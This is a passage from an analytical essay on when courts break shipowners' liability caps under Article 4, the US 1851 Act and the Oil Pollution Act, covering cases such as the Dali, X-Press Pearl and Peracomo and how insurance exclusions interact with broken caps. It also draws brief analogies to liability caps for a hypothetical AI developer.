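They attacked the cap in three ways. First, they argued that a marina was not a "dock", so the statute gave it no cap. Second, they disputed the amount, which depends on the largest British ship to have used the area in the previous five years. The marina's largest visitor measured 140 tons, but a ferry of more than 43,000 tons used the same harbour, and a cap based on the ferry would have exceeded all the claims. Teare rejected both arguments. Third, they raised an Article 4 defence, which he let continue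 because it had, "just, a real prospect of success". 4 Pump Court's *Limitation of liability* (2021) reports that the marina also won in the Court of Appeal on the meaning of "dock".

Teare also noticed that claimants now rarely argue that a defendant should lose the cap because of its conduct, since the right to a cap is "almost indisputable". He suggested that this might be why they instead dispute whether the defendant belongs to the class of people entitled to a cap.

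### Canada and Greece

In October 2008, J.D. Irving was hauling two new turbine rotors for Siemens to a nuclear power station in New Brunswick. It had chartered a barge for the sea journey and hired a naval architect to advise on the move. The transporter carrying the second rotor tipped over during loading and fell into the sea. The barge listed, and the first rotor fell in too. Siemens claimed 45 million Canadian dollars. J.D. Irving, as the barge's charterer, sought to cap its liability at 500,000 dollars, about 1 per cent of the claim.

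The court looked at what J.D. Irving's staff and the naval architect had known. According to the CML CMI Database, Siemens did not prove that the barge was unsuitable for the job, or that any of these people knew that the combination of factors that toppled the transporters would probably do so, and the cap held. The court defined the required knowledge quite narrowly, in terms of the particular way the accident happened, and people who foresee an accident in that much detail usually prevent it.

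In the Greek case, the state claimed €75 million after the container ship *Maersk Launceston* hit the *Kallisto*, a navy minehunter, while leaving Piraeus in October 2020. The collision tore off the minehunter's stern and injured two sailors. The container ship's owners set up a fund of about €33 million. The state argued that the owners had knowingly hired an incompetent captain and failed to train the crew. It also relied on fines the port authorities had imposed on the captain for breaking safety rules.

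All three levels of the Greek courts upheld the cap. According to *Update from Greece* (Adamos, 2025), published by Steamship Mutual, the Supreme Court required proof against the people with authority to hire the crew, and the state had none. The owners produced certificates of the crew's qualifications and training. The fines might show that the captain had been negligent, but the authorities had not fined the company.

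A lower court in Piraeus had decided differently in 2018. A ship's anchor had caught a submarine cable, and the captain insisted on dragging the anchor although he knew something was resisting. The court treated the captain's recklessness as the owners' own and broke their cap. Adamos says the court did not attempt to interpret Article 4.

### Spain, France and Sri Lanka

Oil tankers have their own treaty, with a separate cap and a conduct test worded almost the same as Article 4's. Cömert and Süzel (2022) point out in *Sorumluluk Sınırlarının Kaldırılmasının Yorumlanması ile İlgili Uluslararası Denizcilik Örgütü Kararı* that IMO's 2021 interpretation of that test also extends to the treaties on ship fuel spills, wreck removal and hazardous cargo. Two of the best-known departures from the strict reading came from tanker disasters.

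The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke up and sank off north-western Spain in November 2002. Its owner's cap under the oil treaty was about €22.8 million, which the owner's side deposited with a Spanish court in 2003. In January 2016, Spain's Supreme Court convicted the captain of recklessly damaging the environment. It treated the owner as reckless too, for operating an ageing ship in poor condition, and removed the cap. It also held the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club, liable up to the policy limit of $1 billion. The Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. The Club has spent more than a decade in the English courts resisting payment beyond that deposit.

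The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner's cap was about €12.8 million, but the most important ruling concerned the oil company Total, which had vetted the ship and, in practice, chartered it. The oil treaty protects a charterer from all pollution claims unless its conduct meets the test for breaking an owner's cap. In 2012, France's Cour de cassation held that Total's careless vetting met that test. Total and the other defendants owed about €200 million in damages, most of which Total had already paid after the original trial in 2008. The victims got their money because a rich company lost its immunity, and breaking the owner's cap would have been worth much less to them.

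Sri Lanka's Supreme Court took a different approach. In May 2021, the container ship *X-Press Pearl* arrived off Colombo with a leaking container of nitric acid that earlier ports had refused to unload. The ship caught fire, burned for nearly two weeks and sank. Reed Smith, a law firm, says the ship released an estimated 75 billion plastic pellets and the authorities banned fishing along the affected coast for a year. In 2023, a London court capped the operator's liability at £19 million, or about $25 million. Sri Lanka is appealing the decision, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

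In July 2025, in *MV X-PRESS PEARL MARINE ENVIRONMENTAL POLLUTION CASE*, the Supreme Court of Sri Lanka ordered the ship's owner, operator and local agent to pay an initial $1 billion. The court found that they had intentionally withheld critical information from the authorities, but it based their liability on the principle that polluters must pay for the harm they cause. It rejected the companies' argument that this principle had no role where Parliament had already passed a marine pollution law. It also imposed absolute liability, which does not depend on what anybody knew.

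The ship's insurer was again the London P&I Club. Schuler (2025) reports in *X-Press Feeders Blasts ‘Extraordinary’ Sri Lanka Court Ruling Over X-Press Pearl Disaster* that the insurer complained that the judges had ordered the payment without hearing witnesses or expert evidence, and had rejected the principles behind liability caps. The insurer has an interest in the caps, but its complaint about the procedure deserves some weight because courts elsewhere may be less willing to enforce an award of this size if the defendants had little chance to contest the facts.

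By February 2026, the local agent had paid 300 million rupees (roughly $1 million) of the $1 billion, and nobody else had paid anything, according to Shaheid (2026) in *MV X-Press Pearl disaster*. The court had closed the case in January and left the Attorney General to recover the money. He had obtained travel bans against 14 directors of the local agent, and police were investigating their assets. Samarakoon, in *Sri Lanka’s Billion-Dollar X-Press Pearl Judgment Faces Uphill Legal Battle In Singapore*, expects serious legal obstacles to enforcing the judgment in Singapore, where the operator is based.

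The operator refused to pay the first instalment of $250 million because it feared setting a precedent. But Container News' *X-Press Feeders holds off $250M payment in X-Press Pearl Case* reports that the operator and its insurer had already spent more than $170 million, including on wreck removal. That is almost seven times the London cap. The 1976 convention allows states to exclude wreck removal costs from the cap, which may explain part of the difference. A shipowner can therefore pay much more than its cap for a disaster, even if no court breaks the cap.

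### Why successes are rare

| Case | Whose conduct the court judged | Cap | Claims or award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantik Confidence* | Sole shareholder and director | £7.3 million | €10.2 million from one of several claimants | Broken |
| *Saint Jacques II* | Part-owner who was also the skipper | £76,000 | $700,000 | Allowed to go to trial |
| *Holyhead Marina* | Two directors | £550,000 | £5 million | Allowed to go to trial |
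| *J.D. Irving v Siemens* | Company staff and naval architect | C$500,000 | C$45 million | Held |
| *Maersk Launceston* | People with authority to hire the crew | €33 million | €75 million | Held |
| *Prestige* | Captain and owner | €22.8 million | Over €1.4 billion | Broken |
| *Erika* | Oil company that vetted the ship | Full immunity as charterer | About €200 million | Immunity lost |
| *X-Press Pearl* | Owner, operator and local agent | $25 million in London | $1 billion initially | Not applied in Sri Lanka |

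Courts rarely break the cap, perhaps because shipowners are seldom reckless, but the cases give this explanation only limited support. The owners of the *Saint Jacques II* admitted recklessness, and the owner in *Peracomo* kept his cap despite wilful misconduct. Much of the very bad conduct at sea, as on the *Solong*, is the crew's and does not count against the owner. Reckless decisions in head offices may be rarer, or just harder for outsiders to discover. The judgments are not enough to tell which, because claimants who find no evidence usually don't sue.

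Another possibility is that the strongest claims settle. If the Holyhead boat owners had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the cap and could collect in full if they did, their claims would be worth about £1 million before legal costs, nearly twice the cap. The marina might sensibly have paid more than £550,000 to avoid a trial. An owner with damaging documents has even more reason to settle, because a ruling against it would also endanger its insurance. Sri Lanka's Attorney General told Shaheid that marine pollution claims are normally negotiated and rarely reach a full trial.

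Settlements are usually private, so nobody can rule out that claimants often get more than the cap by threatening to prove recklessness. But if they did, they would probably make the threat often, and Teare observed that they rarely do. They prefer to argue about what counts as a dock. Many disputes probably settle for a share of the capped fund.

The cases better support the view that the test is very hard to meet. In Canada, Siemens failed to prove knowledge, and in Greece the state failed to connect the captain's conduct to anyone in authority. The results also change when courts relax these requirements. Judges in Piraeus reached opposite conclusions about two reckless or negligent captains depending on whether they counted the captain's conduct as the owner's. This comparison is imperfect because the facts and the scale of the harm differed. The Spanish, French and Sri Lankan judges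 were also ruling on disasters that damaged their own coasts, which may have made them more sympathetic to the victims. However, the Greek courts upheld a foreign ship's cap against their own navy.

Business size also seems to matter. In all three English cases where the defence made progress, one or two people ran the business and had dealt with the danger themselves. No English claimant has broken the 1976 cap of a company with several layers of management between its ships and its directors. Such companies may be better run, but the rule about whose knowledge counts also favours them.

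A penalty can deter people even if courts almost never impose it. If every owner believed they would lose the cap by sinking a ship for the insurance money, and nobody did it, there would be no cases. Deterrence depends on an owner's chance of losing the cap if they behave badly, which the number of successful challenges does not measure. To measure the deterrent effect directly, researchers would need to compare accident rates under strict and lenient versions of the test, allowing for differences in ships, routes and safety inspections. The judgments do not contain the data for that comparison.

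Past cases give owners some idea of what to expect. Someone planning to sink a ship can see that Agaoglu lost his company's cap on circumstantial evidence. Agaoglu himself presumably knew the risk and went ahead anyway. An owner who merely tolerates a dangerous captain can find no English case in which that was enough to break the cap. Such an owner still has the ship, the crew and the company's reputation to protect, and may face regulators and prosecutors. But the remote prospect of losing the cap probably adds little to those reasons to be careful.

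## Caps that are easier to break

Shipping and oil law include three conduct tests that are easier for claimants to meet than Article 4's, because they don't require proof that anyone knew a loss would probably happen. An owner can lose its cap if it was at fault or knew of the fault that caused the accident, if there was gross negligence, or if someone broke a safety regulation. The United States, which never joined the 1976 convention, uses versions of all three tests.

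### The owner's own fault or knowledge

To keep the cap under the 1957 convention, owners had to disprove their own "actual fault or privity" (privity means being a party to someone else's fault), and ordinary carelessness in head office was enough to lose it. In *The Lady Gwendolen*, an English case from 1965, a ship belonging to the brewer Guinness hit an anchored vessel in thick fog at close to full speed. The captain regularly went too fast in fog, and Guinness lost its cap because nobody at the company had checked the ship's logs, which would have revealed this. Under this test, the *Solong*'s owners would have been in far more danger of losing their cap, since they would have had to show that they had supervised their captain properly.

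The US Act of 1851 works in a similar way. Its cap depends on the ship's value after the accident. For deaths and injuries, the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* adds a minimum fund of $420 per ton for many seagoing ships. Where that minimum doesn't apply, the cap can fall to almost nothing. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled nearly 120,000 tons of oil into the English Channel in 1967, its owner capped its liability at $50, the value of the one lifeboat that survived (Stevenson 2025, *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts*).

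American courts decide these cases in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024). Claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. The owner must then prove that it had no privity or knowledge of that fault. If nobody can establish what head office knew, the owner loses the cap, whereas under Article 4 the owner would keep it.

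The owner has to show that it chose a competent crew and corrected any defects that reasonable diligence would have revealed. It cannot rely on ignorance, because courts also count what it had the means of knowing. *Limitation of Liability* (Allen, 2000) cites a 1932 Supreme Court decision under which an owner must both give its employees safety instructions and check that they follow them.

Many more people's knowledge counts than under Article 4, including that of any manager or superintendent who supervises the part of the business where the loss arose. For deaths and injuries, what the captain knew when the voyage began also counts, so a shipowner can lose its cap for some claims from an accident and keep it for others. In a 1959 case, the shipowner lost its cap against the families of dead seamen because the captain had known that the ship was unseaworthy, but kept it against the cargo's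 owners.

Two crashes show when courts let shipowners keep their liability cap. In *Omega Protein*, a fishing vessel hit an oil platform because its captain kept a poor lookout and used the radar poorly. The owner had no rules about when to switch on the anti-collision alarm, but the captain had a spotless record, and the owner kept its cap. In *Hercules Carriers*, a cargo ship destroyed 1,200 feet of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people. Some of the crew held invalid licences, and the owner had an unwritten policy of telling crews to disobey certain maritime rules, so it lost its cap.

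Owners lose these cases more often than they win them. Allen cites a Maritime Law Association study of 166 judgments between 1953 and 1996, in which courts granted the cap 63 times (38 per cent). Stevenson uses the association's figures to argue that owners have gradually become more successful. They won 14 of 57 cases from 1961 to 1976, 11 of 28 from 1976 to 1982, and 17 of 37 from 1982 to 1996. But subtracting these from Allen's totals leaves 21 wins in 44 earlier cases, a rate of 48 per cent, so courts may only have returned to an older pattern. Like the English figures, these exclude settled claims. Even so, these courts broke the cap 103 times in 44 years, compared with once in England since 1986.

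Allen expected the cap to become even harder to keep once ships had to follow the international safety code, because the code requires companies to set up systems for reporting problems to managers ashore. Baker, applying Article 4 to the *Solong*, refused to infer from such reporting rules that the company's executives had known anything.

### The *Dali*

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power twice as it left Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within a week, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or cap it at about $43.7 million. Insurance Journal reports that the ship was worth about $90 million before the crash.

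In its *United States' Claim and Answer* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice argued against the cap on the grounds that the companies had known about the ship's defects. A previous captain had written that heavy vibration had been reported to Synergy. Instead of removing the cause, the companies had allegedly braced an electrical transformer and wedged a cargo hook against it. To save money, they had also fuelled the generators with a pump that could not restart by itself after a blackout. An engineer would have had to go down 55 steps to press the restart button.

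The companies denied fault, and no court has ruled on these allegations. In 2025 federal investigators traced the first blackout to a single loose wire and also blamed the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. The owners could have argued that no reasonable inspection would have found the wire. *Baltimore bridge collapse*, by the insurance broker Lockton, suggests that the owners might have kept the cap after a single unforeseen power failure, but that an earlier blackout on the ship weakened their case.

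Article 4 would probably have protected the companies even if every allegation were true. A manager who tolerates vibration and the wrong pump may know that a blackout is likely, but most blackouts don't destroy bridges. The cap would have been similar, since the 1976 convention's formula now gives a 100,000-ton ship a property cap of roughly $60 million. The important difference was that the American test required the companies to prove that their managers neither knew of these faults nor should have discovered them.

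The burden of proof also affected the evidence. The *Dali* claimants completed disclosure, a stage the *Solong* claimants never reached, and Maryland's experts spent about ten hours inspecting the ship. In May 2026 the companies said that a dozen employees and crew members were refusing to travel to the trial because they feared detention, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial to Begin June 1 After Judge Denies Motion*. This was a serious problem for the companies because they had to prove what their managers did not know.

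#### Who settled

Most claimants settled before a judge could decide whether the cap applied.

| Claimant | Settlement with Grace Ocean and Synergy |
|---|---|
| US government | About $102 million, October 2024 |
| ACE American, the bridge's property insurer | $350 million, 2026 |
| State of Maryland | $2.25 billion, final in May 2026 |
| Families of the six dead workers, and injured survivors | Undisclosed |
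| The road crew's employer, an electricity company and most cargo claimants | Undisclosed |

The disclosed payments total about $2.7 billion, some 62 times the cap the companies had claimed. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that ACE American's settlement equalled what the insurer had reportedly paid Maryland under its policy. None of the civil settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026). Maryland kept its claims against Hyundai.

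Judge James Bredar had scheduled a trial on the cap for 1 June 2026. Two days before, the companies asked for a delay, the remaining parties agreed, and he postponed the trial indefinitely. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) reports that 11 of the original 54 claims were still open.

On 25 August, Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims. He applied *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally prevents people from recovering economic losses caused by negligence unless their own property was damaged. He rejected claims from longshoremen who had lost work, a sugar refiner and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth. The claims he allowed to proceed included Baltimore's for a damaged water main, the county's for debris on its shoreline, and some for cargo, according to The Maritime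 Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* (2026). Whether the companies could keep their cap made no difference to the businesses whose claims he dismissed.

#### What the settlement shows

The size of Maryland's $2.25 billion settlement suggests that both sides thought the cap might well fail. If Maryland could have collected $3 billion without the cap and almost nothing with it, the settlement would match a 75 per cent chance of breaking the cap. If the state could have collected $4.5 billion without the cap, the settlement would match a 50 per cent chance. With a 5 per cent chance, Maryland could have expected at most about $225 million. These figures are rough, since a company may pay extra to avoid a ruinous judgment.

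The companies' position had other weaknesses besides the looser conduct test. Synergy managed the ship but did not own it, so it might not have been entitled to any cap. Bredar had left that question for trial. Squire Patton Boggs' *Without Limits* explains that a manager qualifies only if it has enough control of the ship to count as its acting owner. If Synergy had failed to show this, it would have owed full damages for ordinary negligence. Federal prosecutors had also indicted two Synergy companies and a superintendent, and Baltimore's lawyers argued that a conviction would settle the question of the cap. The indictments became public only after Maryland had agreed in principle to settle, though the city's lawyers said that everyone had expected them.

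The federal settlement is weaker evidence because most of the government's spending went to clearing the channel, and lawyers disagree about whether the 1851 cap covers such costs. Allen lists wreck removal among the claims the cap does not cover, while Witherington, in *The Bridge is Falling*, thinks the cap probably applied to much of the government's claim.

Insurance seems to have limited the final sum more than the statute did. The companies were insured by their P&I club, which shares its largest claims with other clubs and their reinsurers. S&P Global (2024) reported that together they could pay up to $3.1 billion on one claim. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) says that the state examined the companies' resources and insurance limits before concluding that it could not recover more. Rebuilding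 the bridge may cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to ABA Journal's *Settlement reached in shipping crash that destroyed Baltimore’s Key Bridge*. A court might have awarded less than the rebuilding cost because the old bridge was almost 50 years old, but Maryland probably still bears a large loss.

The settlement is also poor evidence that the American test makes owners careful. The companies risked an uncapped claim whenever the *Dali* entered a US port, yet if the government's allegations are right, they did not stop the vibration or use the proper pump. We can't tell from one accident how many others the test has prevented. But the companies had insurance for more than 70 times the cap, so if they had lost the cap, insurers would have paid most of the extra cost.

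### Gross negligence and broken safety rules

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a company pay for its oil spill up to a cap, whether or not anyone was at fault. The company loses the cap if it, an employee or, in most cases, a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up, so it has a reason to do both.

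The Act does not specify who has to prove gross negligence or a breach. Elsewhere, it expressly requires a company to prove any defence that would free it from liability altogether. A company could argue that Congress would have used similar words if it had wanted companies to prove their right to a cap too. A new law should specify who has the burden of proof, because the *Solong* and the *Dali* show how much depends on it.

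In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for almost three months. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the Oil Pollution Act capped BP's damages at $75 million but did not limit what it owed for removing the oil. That June, under heavy pressure from the White House, BP promised $20 billion for claims. In October it formally waived the cap while denying that it had been grossly negligent.

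BP may have given up little by waiving its $75 million liability cap. A single regulatory breach by a contractor could have removed the cap if it had caused the spill, and defending the cap would have further damaged BP's reputation with the government that licensed its drilling. BP could also afford to pay without the cap, while a smaller company might have fought to keep it.

In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent, partly because people on the rig had misread a pressure test shortly before the blowout. Under Article 4, a mistake by staff at that level would not have counted against the company.

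Because BP had already waived the cap, the finding mattered mainly for civil penalties under a separate law, the Clean Water Act. These penalties go to the government as punishment rather than to victims as compensation, and the $75 million cap never covered them. Gross negligence raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, or from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion for the 3.19 million barrels that Barbier found BP liable for. BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal and state governments, which he approved in 2016, included a penalty of $5.5 billion. Most of the rest paid for environmental damage and for the economic losses of state and local governments. The penalty was about $2 billion more than the government could have obtained for ordinary negligence, so BP's degree of fault still affected what it paid even though it had waived the cap.

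Under a test based on regulations, a court decides whether the company broke a rule and whether the breach caused the accident, so claimants don't have to prove what anyone was thinking. If the rules are narrow, a company can comply with all of them and still be reckless in ways that no regulator foresaw. But almost any carelessness breaks the cap if the rules are as broad as the US offshore requirement to carry out all operations in a safe and workmanlike manner. US regulation of frontier AI is still thin, so a test of this kind would have little effect there until a regulator wrote some rules.

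| Test | Who must prove it | What removes the cap | Whose conduct or knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 convention | Owner must disprove it | The owner's own fault or privity | Senior management |
| US Act of 1851 | Owner must disprove it, once claimants prove fault | Fault the owner knew of or should have discovered | Managers of the relevant work, and the captain in death and injury claims |
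| Oil Pollution Act, gross negligence | Not specified | A serious departure from reasonable care | Company, employees and most contractors |
| Oil Pollution Act, regulations | Not specified | Breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule | Company, employees and most contractors |
| Article 4 | Claimant | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge of probable loss | Directing mind |

The hypothetical developer that skipped $30 million of testing would keep its cap under Article 4. It would probably lose the cap under either test based on the owner's fault or knowledge if its managers had decided to skip the testing. A court might well call that decision grossly negligent, since the testing would have reduced expected harm by $100 million. Under a regulatory test, the developer would lose the cap only if a rule had required the testing.

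Legislators could also combine these tests by keeping recklessness as the standard but making the company prove that its managers were not reckless, or by counting what its safety staff knew as the company's knowledge. Either change would help claimants who cannot see the company's records, without exposing the company to unlimited liability for ordinary mistakes.

### What an easier test does to insurance

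An easily broken cap makes it harder for an insurer to predict what it will pay. Suppose a ship has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $3 billion accident, and its owner has a $50 million cap and enough insurance for the whole loss. If courts never break the cap, the insurer can expect to pay $500,000. If they break it half the time, it can expect to pay about $15 million. An insurer that can only put the chance of the cap being broken between 30 and 70 per cent can expect to pay anywhere from about $9 million to $21 million, and it needs access to $3 billion wherever in that range the true chance lies.

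Some evidence suggests that this raises premiums, but it mostly comes from people with an interest in the answer. Stevenson cites a 1979 estimate that liability premiums might rise by 25 to 30 per cent if owners lost the right to a cap. In 2022, after 34 people died in a fire on the dive boat *Conception*, Congress removed the cap from many small passenger vessels. Some operators then reported that their insurance costs had risen to between two and five times their earlier level. But these reports came through a trade association that was lobbying to restore the cap, and the fire may have led insurers to see dive boats as riskier than before.

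The *Dali* claim surprised insurers even though they knew about the American test. The market first set aside $1.5 billion and later raised this to $2.8 billion, according to Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*. The loss reached a layer of shared reinsurance that no earlier claim had touched, and one reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, according to Rosanes's *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*. Lockton advises shipowners to budget for a 15 to 20 per cent rise in the clubs' reinsurance rates in 2027.

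Yet the clubs raised their cover limit to $3.35 billion in February 2026, and competition among insurers has kept other marine prices low. The increase came before the Maryland settlement, when much of the market still assumed the smaller loss, so the 2027 renewal will be a better test. For now, the *Dali* case suggests that very large amounts of insurance can remain available when a cap is easy to break, but at a higher price.

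Shipping, however, can spread its losses unusually widely. The clubs insure most of the world's ocean-going ships, many of which trade mainly between countries where the cap is almost unbreakable. Premiums from thousands of owners help pay for a rare disaster in an American port. There are only a few frontier developers, and most of the leading ones are American, so they could not spread a loss nearly as widely. Their insurers would be more likely to respond to an easily broken cap by offering less cover.

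## When a broken cap leaves no insurance

The drafters of Article 4 wanted a shipowner to lose its cap at about the point where it also lost its insurance, so that an insurer would never have to pay more than the cap. Lord Diplock, an English judge, supported this principle in the debates before states adopted the convention, according to a Croatian case note, *Gubitak prava na ograničenje odgovornosti i gubitak prava na osigurateljno pokriće* (2014).

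Victims who succeed in breaking the cap may therefore find that the insurer no longer has to pay them.

### The wilful misconduct exclusion

Under section 55(2)(a) of the UK's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, an insurer is not liable for a loss "attributable to the wilful misconduct of the assured" (the policyholder). Unless the policy provides otherwise, the insurer must still pay for losses that would not have happened without misconduct or negligence by the captain or crew. The *Solong*'s owners would therefore not lose their insurance just because their captain had grossly failed in his duties.

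When the policyholder is a company, courts must decide whose misconduct counts as the company's own. Williams (2014), in *Does the right to limit liability inevitably mean that there is insurance*, an article for the P&I club Gard, expects them to look for the directing mind, as they do under Article 4. The exclusion and the conduct test therefore concern much the same people. But the two may require different knowledge, and a Canadian fisherman lost his insurance because of that difference.

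### *Peracomo v TELUS*

Réal Vallée had fished the St Lawrence River for about 50 years, in later years through his one-man company, Peracomo. In 2005 his anchors caught on a submarine cable. Later that year he saw a map in a museum with a line drawn through his fishing area and the word "abandonné" written beside it. He looked at it for a few seconds and concluded that the line marked the cable he had caught.

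In June 2006 Vallée caught the cable again, hauled it up and cut it with an electric saw. A few days later he caught it and cut it again. The cable was a working fibre-optic line owned by the telecommunications company TELUS and the electricity company Hydro-Québec, and the repair cost 980,433.54 Canadian dollars. According to Damar's *Limitation of Liability Without Insurance Benefit*, Vallée turned himself in after reading in the local newspaper that the authorities were looking for the culprit.

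The cap for a boat of that size was 500,000 dollars. The trial judge broke it, which no Canadian court had done before under the 1976 convention. He reasoned that the loss was the damage to the cable, which Vallée had intended, even though Vallée did not expect anyone to repair it. The judge also let the insurer, Royal & Sun Alliance, refuse to pay, so Vallée and his company owed the whole sum without insurance. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with both rulings.

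In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada restored the cap. Vallée knew he was cutting a cable, but he thought it was useless, so he neither intended to cause damage that would need repair nor knew that he probably would. The court did not need to decide whether Article 4 refers to the exact loss that occurred or to that type of loss, the question Baker later faced in the *Solong* case. Vallée would have kept his cap on either reading, according to *Peracomo Inc. v. Telus Communications*, a case summary by Canadian maritime lawyers.

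Four of the five judges nevertheless held that Vallée had lost his insurance. Justice Cromwell, writing for them, pointed out that the convention and Canada's insurance statute differ in purpose and wording. The statute excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct, which in his view includes knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with indifference to the consequences. Vallée had realised that the cable might be live. The law required him to carry up-to-date charts, which would have shown it, and he could have asked about it by radio. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada expands scope of wilful misconduct marine exclusion* quotes Cromwell's answer to the argument that Vallée had honestly believed the cable was dead. Cromwell reasoned that people who take unreasonable risks often wrongly believe that no harm will follow, and that excusing them for it would be "to conflate recklessness with intention".

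Justice Wagner agreed about the cap but would have made the insurer pay. He thought the outcome under both laws depended on whether Vallée knew, when he cut the cable, that he would do harm. Someone who considers the possible consequences and sincerely decides there will be none is mistaken, perhaps foolishly, but his misconduct is not wilful. Wagner objected that the majority had treated a duty to know as if it were knowledge.

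#### Should the two tests match?

Damar (2018), a maritime lawyer at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg, agrees with Wagner, partly on historical grounds, that an owner should lose the cap and the insurance together. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 removed an airline's cap for "wilful misconduct" or whatever fault a country's courts considered equivalent. Courts in civil-law countries such as France treated gross negligence as equivalent, so claimants sought out favourable courts. In 1955 states replaced the phrase with the wording that the shipping drafters later borrowed. Damar therefore reads the Article 4 test as a definition of wilful misconduct.

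This is good evidence of what the drafters of Article 4 intended, but weaker evidence about the insurance exclusion, because Parliament wrote the British version in 1906 and cannot have meant it to match a formula from 1955. The definitions that Cresswell collected in the Air Malta case are also wider than Article 4. Damar has a stronger point about Cromwell's phrase "reckless indifference in the face of a duty to know", which could describe ordinary negligence if a court took it literally. But Cromwell also found that Vallée actually knew of the risk, so the result does not depend on that phrase.

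Williams calls the ruling on insurance surprising, because shipowners and insurers had generally assumed that an owner who keeps the cap also keeps its cover. He doubts that Peracomo, as a company, should have lost its insurance at all. Vallée was arguably acting as the boat's captain when he cut the cable, and a captain's misconduct does not end the owner's cover. (Williams concedes that the result may still be right, because the interests of Vallée and his company were so closely connected.)

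Williams also reports that Gard knew of no case in which one of the large P&I clubs had relied on the exclusion after the owner kept its cap. This is some reassurance, but Gard is an insurer with an interest in reassuring its members, and a club could refuse a claim without the dispute becoming public. Vallée's insurer was not a club owned by its policyholders, which may have made it more willing to refuse.

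The majority preserved half of the drafters' design. According to Mondaq, the court thought that conduct bad enough to break the cap should not be insurable, but that uninsurable conduct need not break the cap. This protects insurers from claims above the cap, but it doesn't help the victims of an owner like Vallée, who recover only the capped sum and have to collect it from the owner.

### Who pays in each case

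Suppose a company's ship causes $400 million of harm. The law caps the company's liability at $50 million. The company has $1 billion of liability insurance and $30 million in other assets. Assume for now that the insurer promptly pays victims for any claim the policy covers.

| Cap | Insurance | Owner owes | Insurer pays | Owner pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | $350 million |
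| Kept | Lost | $50 million | Nothing | $30 million | $370 million |
| Broken | Kept | $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Broken | Lost | $400 million | Nothing | $30 million | $370 million |

Most shipping accidents belong in the first row, and *Peracomo* belongs in the second. A deliberate sinking such as that of the *Atlantik Confidence* belongs in the last row if the liability insurer chooses to refuse cover.

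Under a strict reading of Article 4, the third row, a broken cap with insurance still in place, should hardly ever occur, because an owner who goes ahead recklessly, knowing that loss is probable, has almost certainly committed wilful misconduct. It occurs when a court uses a conduct test that is easier to meet. The *Dali*'s owner and manager risked losing their cap in America through carelessness by managers, which liability insurance normally covers, so Maryland could negotiate for far more than the cap and expect insurers to pay. The Piraeus court broke a cap because of a captain's recklessness, which also would not normally end the owner's insurance.

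The victims in this example do worse by proving the Article 4 case than by losing it. If the cap holds, they share $50 million from the insurer. If they break the cap and the insurer refuses to pay, they are owed $400 million by a company that has $30 million. When breaking the cap also ends the insurance, victims gain only if the owner's assets are worth more than the insured sum they give up. Many shipowners put each ship in a separate company, so a serious accident may destroy the company's main asset.

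Claimants' threat to break a cap is weaker when a finding of recklessness would also release the insurer, because the insurer then has no reason to pay extra to avoid that finding. If the Holyhead boat owners had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the cap and could then collect in full, their claims would be worth about £1 million. If the marina would lose its insurance along with the cap and had only £1 million of its own, the claims would be worth about £595,000, hardly more than the cap. Some claimants with evidence of recklessness may therefore have good reason not to use it.

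The sums are different for a firm with large assets and little insurance. The invented AI developer has $2 billion of assets and only $300 million of insurance, so victims of its $10 billion accident would still gain by breaking its $1 billion cap, even if the insurer then refused to pay. If the developer kept its cap but lost its insurance, as Vallée did, the victims would still receive $1 billion, and the developer would pay all of it instead of $700 million. (Some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether, in which case there is no cover to lose.)

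### What a P&I club has to pay

Insurers often do pay promptly, but the law does not always require them to. Most marine liability insurance comes from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, according to IUMI, the marine insurers' international association. A club traditionally promises to reimburse the shipowner for what the owner has already paid to others, a condition lawyers call "pay to be paid". A bankrupt owner cannot pay first, so the club may never owe anything, even if the accident was ordinary and the owner had paid for its insurance.

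The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld such clauses in 1990 in *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*. Parliament has since stopped insurers from using them against people claiming for death or injury when the policyholder is insolvent, but insurers can still use them against most marine claims for property damage and lost income. In the third row of the example's table, an owner with $30 million could not pay a $400 million judgment first, so the club could use the clause to avoid paying in full.

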